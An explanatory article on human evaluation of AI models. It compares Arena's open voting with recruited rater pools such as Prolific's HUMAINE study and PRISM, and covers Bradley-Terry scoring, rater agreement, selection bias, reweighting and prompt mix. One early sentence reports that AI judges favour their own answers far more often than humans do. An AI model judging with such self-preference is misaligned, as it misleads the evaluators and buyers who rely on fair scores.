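# Open Public Voting or Recruited Raters in the Human Evaluation of AI Models

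## What human evaluation is and where the raters come from

In human evaluation of AI models, people called raters judge what the models produce. A rater reads one or more answers to a prompt (the question or instruction that the model receives) and records a judgement. An evaluator then combines many judgements into a score for each model. Developers use the scores to improve their models, and buyers use them to choose one. Raters come mainly from open platforms and recruited pools. On an open platform, anyone can question models and vote on the answers. The best-known open platform is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A recruited pool consists of people whom the evaluator selects, instructs and usually pays.

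### Why people judge, and with what instruments

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but there is no such key for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice. Researchers long worked around this by writing reference texts and counting how many words and phrases a model's output shared with them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys two decades of criticism of such methods. An open-ended task has far more good answers than any set of references can hold, and measuring overlap rewards text that looks similar even when it means something else. In one experiment the paper describes, raters from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, judged summaries of 100 news articles for relevance, faithfulness to the article and quality of language. ROUGE, the standard overlap measure for summaries, did not correlate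 significantly with any of these judgements.

A newer, cheap method is to have another AI model judge the answers. But Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose them, so evaluators still need human judgements, at least to check the automatic ones.

Raters usually work with one of two instruments. On a rating scale, they give a single answer a number, often from 1 to 5, for some quality such as relevance. In a pairwise comparison, they choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, usually with the option of a tie. Raters can use a scale differently, so one may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3. In *Chatbot Arena*, the main paper on the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for using comparisons, since they could not hold so many users to the same grading rubric. But comparisons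 show only how models rank against each other, so a model can win every one and still be bad at the job.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn a pile of comparisons into a ranking, evaluators mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. It gives each AI model a single strength, ξ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

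$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually show them on a scale from chess. Arena multiplies by 400 and adds 1000, a change it calls purely cosmetic. With ratings R on that scale, and powers of ten in place of powers of *e*, the formula becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

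A model with a 20-point lead wins a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%, of its comparisons with the lower model. A 100-point lead means winning 64%, and a 200-point lead 76%. A user who tried both models a few times would be unlikely to notice a 20-point lead, even though a ranking makes it look like a clear difference in quality. Distinguishing 53% from an even split with the usual 95% confidence takes roughly 1,200 direct comparisons.

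LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the platform's move to Bradley-Terry, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the 53% is a share of points rather than wins. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, had started with Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. Elo updates after every game and counts recent games more heavily, which makes sense for a player who improves. Because a model with fixed weights does not improve, Bradley-Terry can count all its votes equally, regardless of order.

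That assumption can mislead, because a Bradley-Terry strength always depends on the particular raters and prompts. LMSYS faced this problem immediately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning 57% of comparisons between them. Users might have preferred the March version, but LMSYS also considered that the mix of voters and prompts might have shifted over the summer, after that version left the site. It put the March version back online to collect new votes, and after the first 1,000 the model was still doing well.

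Scores also have error margins. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a rank spread next to each model's position, which gives the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

### How far raters agree

If two raters give opposite verdicts on most answers, an average of their verdicts means little. Evaluators therefore measure inter-rater agreement, and they need to correct it for luck. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers from models A and B:

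| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 prefers A** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater 1 prefers B** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of responses, each prefers response A 80% of the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. Two people picking at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had chosen A half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

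Correcting for chance agreement matters in a much-cited check of Arena's votes. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of votes on GPT-4-Turbo against a much weaker model, Llama-2-13B, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers blind, with a search engine to check facts. The voters agreed with one student on 72.8% of the comparisons and with another on 77.8%, and Chiang and colleagues call these rates high. But the voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time, and the students preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, chance alone would produce agreement of about 75% and 73%, which puts the voters' kappas with the two students near zero and 0.2. The students' kappa with each other was about 0.5. On a second pair of models, the voters' kappas with the students were higher, at roughly 0.2 and 0.4, and the students agreed with each other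 less.

So a single Arena vote is weak evidence about which answer was better. The ranking can still be right, because careless errors mostly cancel out over thousands of votes, and in this sample everyone put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead. But these errors also pull win rates towards 50%, which makes models look closer than careful judges would find them. Collecting more votes does not remove errors that lean in one direction.

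### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena's battle mode types any prompt. The site sends it to two unnamed models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can pick a winner, call a tie, mark both answers as bad, or keep chatting until one model does better. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on unnamed models count towards the official rankings, and people may vote as often as they wish. Some models appear under codenames because their makers are testing them before release.

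Voters usually read little before voting. In the data up to January 2024, Chiang and colleagues found an average of 1.3 turns per conversation, so the typical voter asked one question and then decided. The data included about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the site's first leaderboard in May 2023, ranking nine models on 4,700 votes from one week. By the end of June 2026, Arena counted more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of the difference between conversations and votes comes from a mode of the site that has no voting, but the voters are still a self-selected subset of users.

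LMArena started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By May 2025 it was a company, and that month it announced 100 million dollars of seed funding. That September it began selling evaluations based on its users' votes to businesses, developers and AI labs. It renamed itself Arena in January 2026 and reached annualised revenue of 100 million dollars by June. In October investors valued it at 3.1 billion dollars, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

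LMArena's customers include the labs whose models it ranks. It has promised to evaluate every model by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and in December 2025 it published the code that computes the leaderboard. Outsiders can use the code to check the calculations, but not to find out who voted.

### One session in a recruited pool

For example, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran paid sessions with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, the marketplace for research participants that supplied the raters, so they have an interest in favoring recruited pools. They knew each participant's country and recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

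The participant chooses a topic and sees two unnamed models side by side, much as on Arena. A single input box sends each message to both models, so the participant can't ask them different follow-up questions. The participant must complete at least three turns before the rating form opens (the median was six). An AI monitor checks for one-word messages, pasted repeats and other signs of low effort, and warns the participant when it detects them. A third warning ends their part in the study, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of participants. The participant then chooses "A", "B" or "tie" in five categories: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall winner. The median session took about 15 minutes, and participants earned £9 an hour.

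These raters are crowd workers, people without specialist training who take short tasks through a marketplace such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Expert raters have professional training relevant to the answers, as a physician does for medical advice or a translator for translations. Papers use the word "expert" loosely, and the Berkeley students who rechecked Arena's votes were called experts mainly because they were careful. Experts also cost more. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investor research report, puts the rate that the recruiting firm Mercor charges AI labs for doctors, lawyers and PhDs at $60 to $200 an hour. Two hundred 15-minute sessions, or 50 hours of work, would cost £450 in pay at Prolific's rate, before fees, and $3,000 to $10,000 at Mercor's.

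Standing workforces, which companies such as Scale AI manage and pay by the task, fall between the marketplace and the professionals. A very small standing pool can produce a lot of data. By Chiang and colleagues' count, one widely used collection of preference data from the AI company Anthropic holds nearly 339,000 conversations from 143 people. That is about 2,400 each, so the habits of a few individuals can strongly affect the result.

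### A ranking and a study that disagree

Suppose a firm wants a model to answer its customers' questions. In the public ranking, Model A leads Model B by 20 points. The firm also pays 200 crowd workers to have one conversation with each model, and 120 of them prefer B.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the workers' true preference for B probably lies between 53% and 67%, while the ranking implies 47%. The two results would have been compatible if only 108 workers had preferred B. There are three other possible explanations for the difference.

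One difference is who judges the models. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Petrova and colleagues object that a self-selected, anonymous crowd cannot represent the public. The objection is fair, but it also applies, less strongly, to their own raters, who had all signed up to do paid tasks online. Neither group was drawn from the firm's customers.

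Results also depend on what the raters ask the models and what the evaluator asks the raters. When Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on small samples of Arena prompts, using an AI judge, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. A ranking that combines such prompts depends on the mix, so a firm whose customers never ask about Python may see almost none of GPT-4's lead. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, participants judging the same conversations called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner and 65% of the time on trust and safety.

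Raters also differ in why they take part. Arena visitors get free use of the models and often want the answer, so they have a good reason to read it, but nothing obliges them to check it, and a few may vote only to push a favourite up the table. Crowd workers on a fixed fee earn the same whichever model they prefer and gain by finishing early, so paid studies set minimum lengths and monitor effort. These workers may also be asking about something they don't need to know.

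The firm's study differed from the ranking in all three respects, so the firm cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of them changed the result. If the 200 workers had judged answers to a sample of Arena's own prompts and still preferred B, the firm could at least have ruled out the prompts as the cause.

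## Deciding whose judgement the result should stand for

The firm with the two conflicting results had a problem with both, because its customers took part in neither evaluation. It should first have chosen a target population, meaning the people and uses that it wants the result to describe. "Users" is too vague. A health ministry that plans to put a chatbot on its website needs to know what all adults think, including those who have never tried one. An AI lab that wants to keep its subscribers needs to know what people who already use AI think. The firm needs to know what its own customers think, and they may be mostly retired people or mostly electricians.

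These populations can differ a lot even within one pool of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 online workers in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. About 84% had used a language model, directly or inside another product, but only 7% reported using one every day. An evaluator who wanted only daily users would have had about a hundred people left.

The evaluator also has to choose between counting people and counting uses. Suppose one customer in ten asks the model 20 questions a month and the others ask one each. The heavy users ask 69% of the questions. If they prefer Model A and everyone else prefers Model B, A gives the preferred answer to most questions, while B suits most customers. A firm that fears losing customers should probably choose B. An open leaderboard counts each vote equally, so someone who votes fifty times has fifty times the weight of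 someone who votes once.

### Why a huge sample can mislead

Arena's data comes from people who chose to use the site and then chose to vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out. The French government runs a similar site, and its team reports in *compar:IA* (2026) that the users skew towards people already interested in AI.

It is tempting to think that millions of votes make up for this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why they may not. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, wrote the error of any sample average as a product of three numbers:

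$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

In a comparison of models A and B, each person in the population counts as 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B, so the population average is A's true share of support. *f* is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the preferences, which is 0.5 when the population splits evenly. ρ is the correlation between taking part and preferring A across the whole population.

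To derive the formula, let R be 1 for everyone who votes and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the preference. The sample average equals the population average of R × G, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation between R and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. Because the derivation uses only algebra, the formula holds for any sample, provided that people report their preferences truthfully.

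Suppose a billion people use AI, they split evenly between A and B, and a million of them vote once each. Then *f* is 0.001, and the middle term is √999, or about 31.6. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, so A gets about 58% of the votes instead of 50%. The usual margin of error for a million votes is a tenth of a percentage point, so the leaderboard would show a very narrow interval around the wrong number. A random sample with the same typical error would need only f / ((1 − f)ρ²) people, which is 40. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

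A correlation of 0.005 sounds like nothing, but here it's a fairly strong slant. It means that 1,158 in every million of A's supporters vote, against 842 in every million of B's, so A's supporters are 38% more likely to vote. When so few people take part, the correlation could not go above 0.032 even if every single voter preferred A. I​t is easier to judge what is plausible by looking at the difference in turnout:

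| How much likelier A's supporters are to vote | A's share of votes (truth: 50%) | Shift in A's lead on the leaderboard | Random sample with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 2 points | 40,000 people |
| 10% | 52.4% | 17 points | 440 people |
| 38% | 57.9% | 55 points | 40 people |

More votes would not improve any of these figures if the difference in turnout stayed the same. A 10% difference would be enough to produce most of the 20-point lead the firm saw in the public ranking. A difference of that size could easily arise if, for example, programmers vote more than other people and prefer the models that write better code.

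For Arena, the correlation of 0.005 is an assumption. Nobody has measured it there, and the votes alone aren't enough to do so because they come only from people who took part. Meng got his figure from the 2016 US presidential election, where the official count later gave the true answer. Using a large online survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. By his rough guess, all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, they were about as accurate as a random sample of 400. But at a 1% sampling rate, −0.005 means that Trump's supporters were only about 10% less likely to respond than other voters. Applying the same correlation to a sample of one in a thousand therefore assumes a much stronger slant than Meng found, and the middle row of the table is closer to his evidence.

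To measure the slant on Arena, someone would have to draw a random sample of the target population, have them judge the same models on the same mix of prompts, and compare the results with Arena's.

Some statisticians think the framework can be too harsh on large surveys. After researchers used it to criticise two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, *Big data, big problems* (2021) replied that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and can't show whether a survey is good for tracking trends. The point about trends is a good one, because if the same kinds of people keep taking part, their slant is about the same each month and mostly drops out of the monthly change. That can't be assumed for Arena, whose models face what *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) calls a "large and changing public". LMSYS had this difficulty when it tried to explain why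 the March version of GPT-4 was ahead of the June one.

A small sample can be just as slanted, but the slant does less harm because the stated margin of error is wider. With the 10% difference in turnout, the usual 95% interval still contains the true share about 84% of the time if 400 people take part, but almost never if a million do. Very high turnout also limits the slant. If 90% of a firm's customers vote and opinion is evenly split, A's share can't come out above 55.6%, even if every customer who stayed away prefers B.

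### Reweighting the raters

An evaluator who knows something about the raters can remove part of the slant. Suppose younger people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, and older people prefer B by the same margin. The sample is 60% young, but the target population is only 30% young.

| | Prefer A | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Younger people** | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| **Older people** | 40% | 40% | 70% |
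| **A's overall share** | | **52%** | **46%** |

A wins in the sample and loses in the population, although the preferences within each group are the same. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group to match its share of the population. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and each older rater gets 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75.

The correction makes the result somewhat less precise. With these weights, 1,000 raters give about as precise an answer as 730 equally weighted ones. The loss of precision grows steeply when a group is rare in the sample. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters were older, each would count 35 times, and the result would depend mostly on those 20 people.

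Outsiders can't do any of this with Arena's votes. The public Arena data that Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* include the language and time of each vote but not who cast it. This gap is the best argument for a recruited pool, where the evaluator can ask people their age.

But weighting assumes that the raters in each group resemble the people in that group who did not take part. Suppose that older people who join online panels prefer B by 60 to 40, but that older people in general split evenly. A's true share is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 53%. The unweighted estimate of 52% was nearly right. Weighting changed it to 46%, which wrongly made B the winner, and researchers could not detect this error from the sample alone.

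Weighting also can't bring in groups that nobody recruited or correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded. Meng extended his formula to weighted averages and found that weights usually reduce the error, but that in a large population nobody knows them accurately enough to match random sampling. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a poll for the 2024 US election that was still biased after its organisers had matched the sample to the population. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the "effective sample size" that survey software reports reflects only the precision lost to uneven weights, like the drop from 1,000 to 730, and leaves out any remaining selection bias.

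### HUMAINE: a ranking weighted to the census

Petrova and colleagues designed their study, HUMAINE, so that they could weight the results in this way. Participants from 22 groups in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The groups were three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, supporters of three political camps in the United States, and supporters of five parties in Britain. Within each group, an algorithm chose pairs of models whose outcome was hardest to predict, since those comparisons give the most information.

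The number of separate people may be lower than the 23,404 participants the researchers report, because someone who belonged to several groups could take part once for each and get paid every time. An earlier abstract by Petrova and colleagues gave 21,352 participants, and Prolific's own article, *HUMAINE* (2025), gives the same number for completed feedback forms, so "participants" may mean sessions.

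Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. That is only five to seven for each of the 378 possible pairs of models, too few for 22 separate rankings. The researchers therefore fitted one hierarchical model to all the data. Every AI model gets a baseline skill θ, plus a small adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political camp. For a given rater, A's advantage over B is:

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_A - u_B)$$

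Here *u* is the sum of the three adjustments that apply to that rater. The statistical model learns how much preferences vary by age, by ethnicity and by politics. Where the data show little variation, it pulls the adjustments towards zero, so a few odd votes in a small group don't produce a large effect. It extends Bradley-Terry to allow for ties:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

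A larger ν means more ties. Finally, the researchers average each model's adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, and convert the result into the number of points the model would be expected to score if it played every other model once.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A DeepSeek model was second, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Newer models have since replaced these, so the differences between groups are of more lasting interest than the ranking. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and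 tenth in the older one.

Some of this movement is surely noise, because models that are nearly tied swap places easily. But noise would affect the ethnic and political groups too, so it probably doesn't explain why age matters about twice as much. The cause is less clear, but participants chose their own topics, so older people may have ranked the models differently because they asked about different things.

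Older people also called ties more often than the youngest group did, in 12.5% of overall comparisons against 9.7%, and in 39% of comparisons on task performance against 32%. The category being judged affected the rate of ties far more than age did. On trust and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties. The researchers suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that the conversations may seldom have raised the issue, leaving people little basis for comparison.

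Prolific gave two rather different answers about how much all this matters to someone choosing a model. In the paper, Petrova and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is insufficient. In the company's 2025 article, *HUMAINE*, they write that the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. These can both be true, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was a safe choice for a general audience, but a firm whose customers are mostly young Americans would have had good reason to look at Magistral.

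HUMAINE covers only the United States and Britain, and all its raters belong to a paid online panel. The researchers didn't weight by education, income or gender. Education is a particular concern because Kirk and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, and their sample skewed towards educated people. If graduates prefer different models from other people, HUMAINE's weights won't correct for a similar skew. The statistical model also adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics separately, so it can miss a preference that appears only in a combination, such as among older Conservatives. Because the weights are meant to represent the whole population, the ranking describes adults in general, and an AI lab interested in current users would need different weights.

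Prolific's commercial interest goes beyond supplying the raters. Its *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes HUMAINE to AI labs, and the company now sells help with designing and running evaluations, according to its *Product Updates*. The researchers released their data, so others can check the ranking, but nobody can tell from the data whether people outside the panel would have judged differently.

### How far the ranking depends on who is asked

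Kirk and colleagues had already shown with PRISM, their 2024 dataset, that model rankings change with the sample of raters. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects because they expected people to disagree most on those.

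The rankings varied considerably with where participants lived. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall, one of Meta's Llama models was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than in PRISM. They couldn't tell whether the difference came from the people, their reasons for taking part or their prompts, which were more often about coding in Arena. PRISM also instructed its models to limit answers to 50 words, which is unlike normal use.

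The researchers then ran a simulation in which they drew a small group from their US sample, let it choose its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population liked less. A group of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than a group of 100 drawn from everyone. A group of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better than a mixed group for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. An evaluator's choice of raters can therefore improve the average result and still make a minority worse off.

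When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, it was their favourite only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. That seems right, although 45% is also clearly above the 25% expected by chance.

Better sampling doesn't fully solve the problem if people want different things, because an accurate average can still be a poor guide for many of them. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues show this in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) with six models, *a* to *f*. In their example, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The model earlier in the alphabet therefore wins every pairing by 60 to 40. Bradley-Terry puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, which are the three models the 40% like least.

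They also construct a second population with the same 60 to 40 result for every pair, in which each person's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, so the top three include a favourite for everybody. Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking for both populations because it uses only the pairwise results.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, a test from the theory of elections. A list of the top *k* models fails if more than 1/*k* of the users prefer the same omitted model to every model on the list. In the divided population, 40% prefer *f* to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the list fails. Putting *f* in the top three would fix it.

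They then simulated users based on Arena's data, with 20 models and a cluster of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users kept close to the typical ranking for their category, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five failed the test. Rankings built with the researchers' own methods passed in every case. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. In their January 2026 draft, the proof for a full ranking allows roughly 64/*k* of users to prefer an excluded model, where *k* is the number of models in the list, and that share exceeds 100% when *k* is below 64. The practical case for the methods therefore depends on simulations in which the researchers chose how strongly users would cluster.

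There is still little evidence that real voters divide like this. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes, split by language and task, and found that the rankings differed enormously. Grok-4 was among the top five overall and came last of 52 models in votes on Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. However, the researchers included groups with as few as 50 votes, in which each model appears about twice on average, and they tested each ranking on the same votes used to build it. Random noise would also produce very different rankings under those conditions. The paper also overstates how close the top models are, because it gives the win rate for a 50-point lead as 53% when it is 57%.

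Finding out whether voters form camps would require many votes from each person. Haghtalab and colleagues' proposed method also requires this, because it chooses each new pair of models partly from the user's earlier answers, and the number of comparisons per person grows with the length of the list. Arena's early users averaged fewer than three conversations each, while a paid rater can make thirty comparisons in an afternoon.

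## Choosing the questions the models are asked

An evaluation uses a sample of questions as well as a sample of people. The firm's 200 workers and Arena's voters asked the models different questions, and that alone could have made different models rank first. An evaluator can collect questions that people ask in ordinary use, invite visitors to try the models, let paid participants pick a topic, or write the prompts in advance.

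### Where the prompts come from

Evaluators usually want to know how models handle questions from ordinary use. Scale AI collects such questions for Showdown, its ranking of models. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users chat with a model for their own purposes, and the app occasionally offers to show another model's answer beside the first, so users choose their questions before they are asked to vote.

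Ordinary use produces few of the questions where a bad answer would do the most harm. If one customer question in a thousand is about an electric shock, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The shortage of such questions may be one reason for HUMAINE's many ties on trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities separately, with questions about sensitive topics and high-stakes advice.

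Some visitors to Arena, a site for comparing models, type the first thing that comes to mind. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) report in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that many newcomers opened with "hello" or something similar. The team therefore capped each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts at 25 copies, which removed 8.6% of the votes. The cap was sensible, but it means that even on an open platform, the operator partly chooses the prompts behind the ranking.

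HUMAINE's participants could choose any topic, but they had to come up with one because the session was a paid task. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sports at 8.8%. According to an AI model's ratings of the transcripts, users got what they wanted 92.6% of the time, so few of these conversations seem to have pushed a model to failure.

Fixed prompts give the evaluator the most control. For HUMAINE's pilot study, Petrova and colleagues gave 514 Americans the same six tasks, such as planning a week's meals and following up on a job application. Each person used six models, one per task, in random order. This produced about 86 conversations for each combination of model and task, so no model could do well just because it was given the easier tasks. However, the results cover only those six tasks, none of which involved programming. Participants also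 have little reason to check the answers to a made-up task, such as the train times for a European trip they will never take.

An evaluator can get some of both advantages by having every model answer the same random sample of real prompts. This leaves out follow-up questions, which can affect the scores. Since May 2025, Arena's visitors have been able to keep asking questions after a vote. Two new models then answer, and they receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini models did better when the previous answer came from another Gemini model, which may explain part of their drop.

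### What people ask on each platform

The best public evidence on ordinary use comes from ChatGPT's logs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from individual accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025 and used an AI model to classify one message from each. The table compares their results with the task mixes of three evaluations.

| Where people asked | Who counted | What they counted | Technical tasks | Other large categories |
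|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arena** | LMArena | Prompts, with overlapping labels | Coding 25.8%, maths 6.9% | Hard prompts 37.3%, instruction following 21.0%, creative writing 11.7% |
| **Showdown** | Scale AI | Prompts, one label each | Coding 12.4%, reasoning 4.0% | Mostly questions, chitchat and requests to generate text |
| **HUMAINE** | Petrova and colleagues | Conversations, one label each | Technical assistance 2.4% | Information seeking 71.5%, personal advice 10.5% |
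| **ChatGPT** | Chatterji and colleagues | Messages, one label each | Programming 4.2%, calculation 3.0% | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24% |

These categories match poorly. A difficult coding request on Arena counts as both coding and a hard prompt, so Arena's full list of shares adds up to 134%. HUMAINE had a separate label for coding, but it is one of 12 task types whose individual shares the paper doesn't give. Together, these 12 types make up 10.7% of conversations.

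"Information seeking" is also much broader in HUMAINE than in the ChatGPT study, which puts tutoring and how-to advice under practical guidance. Counting practical guidance as information seeking raises ChatGPT's share to 53%, much closer to HUMAINE's 71.5%. HUMAINE's figure may also be a little high, because its classifier received a sample answer with "information seeking" filled in as the task, which could have biased it towards that label.

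Writing accounts for 24% of ChatGPT messages, and two-thirds of those ask for changes to text the user supplied. In HUMAINE, writing would make up less than 11% of conversations even if every unlisted conversation were about it. People rarely seem to bring their own drafts to a paid study.

Even two counts from the same app can differ. Scale AI's technical report lists chitchat among Showdown's main tasks. But in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) classified 583,043 opening prompts from Scale's chat app and found that less than 5% were chitchat and that problem solving was the largest group. They used only four broad types, so their problem-solving group probably includes many prompts that the technical report would classify as questions or coding.

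A new classifier can also change the mix of prompt categories even when the prompts stay the same. When LMArena switched to a different AI model for labelling, the share of prompts labelled as instruction-following fell sharply. LMArena had tested both models against labels from four other AI models. Based on the accuracy figures from that test, the switch alone would halve the share.

Still, coding's share on Arena is six times programming's share on ChatGPT, and differences in labeling probably don't explain most of that gap. Whether Arena has too much coding depends on the target population. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and suggest that programmers had moved to tools outside the chat window. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the logs to September 2026. It likewise leaves out companies' accounts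 and the coding agent Codex, so it understates technical use.

Practical guidance, writing and information seeking are still the most common uses of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Requests to make or analyse images and other media, which a text-only evaluation misses, have grown to 7.8% of messages, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The firm would do better to count the kinds of questions its own customers ask than to borrow any of these mixes.

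### How the mix alone can reverse a result

Suppose Model A beats Model B on 60% of coding prompts and 46% of everything else. If coding makes up 40% of the prompts, A wins overall:

$$0.40 \times 60\% + 0.60 \times 46\% = 51.6\%$$

If coding makes up 5%, A loses:

$$0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 46\% = 46.7\%$$

The models and the voters' tastes are the same in both cases. A wins whenever coding exceeds 28.6% of prompts. With the coding shares in the table, A would lose narrowly on Arena, with 49.6%, and more clearly on Showdown, with 47.7%.

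Model rankings change with the topics of the prompts. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang sorted about 52,000 English prompts from the summer of 2024 into topics. Claude did better than Gemini on programming but worse on creative writing.

An evaluator who knows the target mix of questions can correct for the difference, much as post-stratification corrects for the mix of raters. The evaluator uses the same classifier to label the evaluation's prompts and a sample of the target population's questions, then calculates A's win rate in each category and averages the rates, weighting each by the category's share of the target population's questions. The firm would calculate the win rates from Arena's votes and weight them by how often its own customers ask questions in each category.

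As with raters, reweighting reduces precision most when a category is rare in the evaluation but common in the target population. If 5% of 1,000 votes are on coding and the target is 40%, the reweighted result is about as precise as one from 280 unweighted votes, so it is worth collecting extra votes on prompts in such categories.

The method also assumes that prompts within a category are alike. Tang and colleagues found that grouping prompts differently moved questions about AI out of programming and into their own category. Gu and colleagues found that health professionals ask mostly about patient care, while other people ask more about sleep, exercise and their own symptoms. A hospital that gave "health" the right weight could still get a ranking based on questions about sleep rather than patient care.

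In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace fixed categories with a language model trained to read a prompt and predict a Bradley-Terry strength for every AI model on that prompt. The firm could enter a month of customers' questions and get a ranking for that set. In January 2025, a system that used these predictions to choose a model for each prompt reached first place on Chatbot Arena. So the method can predict what Arena's voters like, but the firm would still be relying on those voters' taste rather than its customers'.

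### GPT-5 in ordinary chats and in deliberate tests

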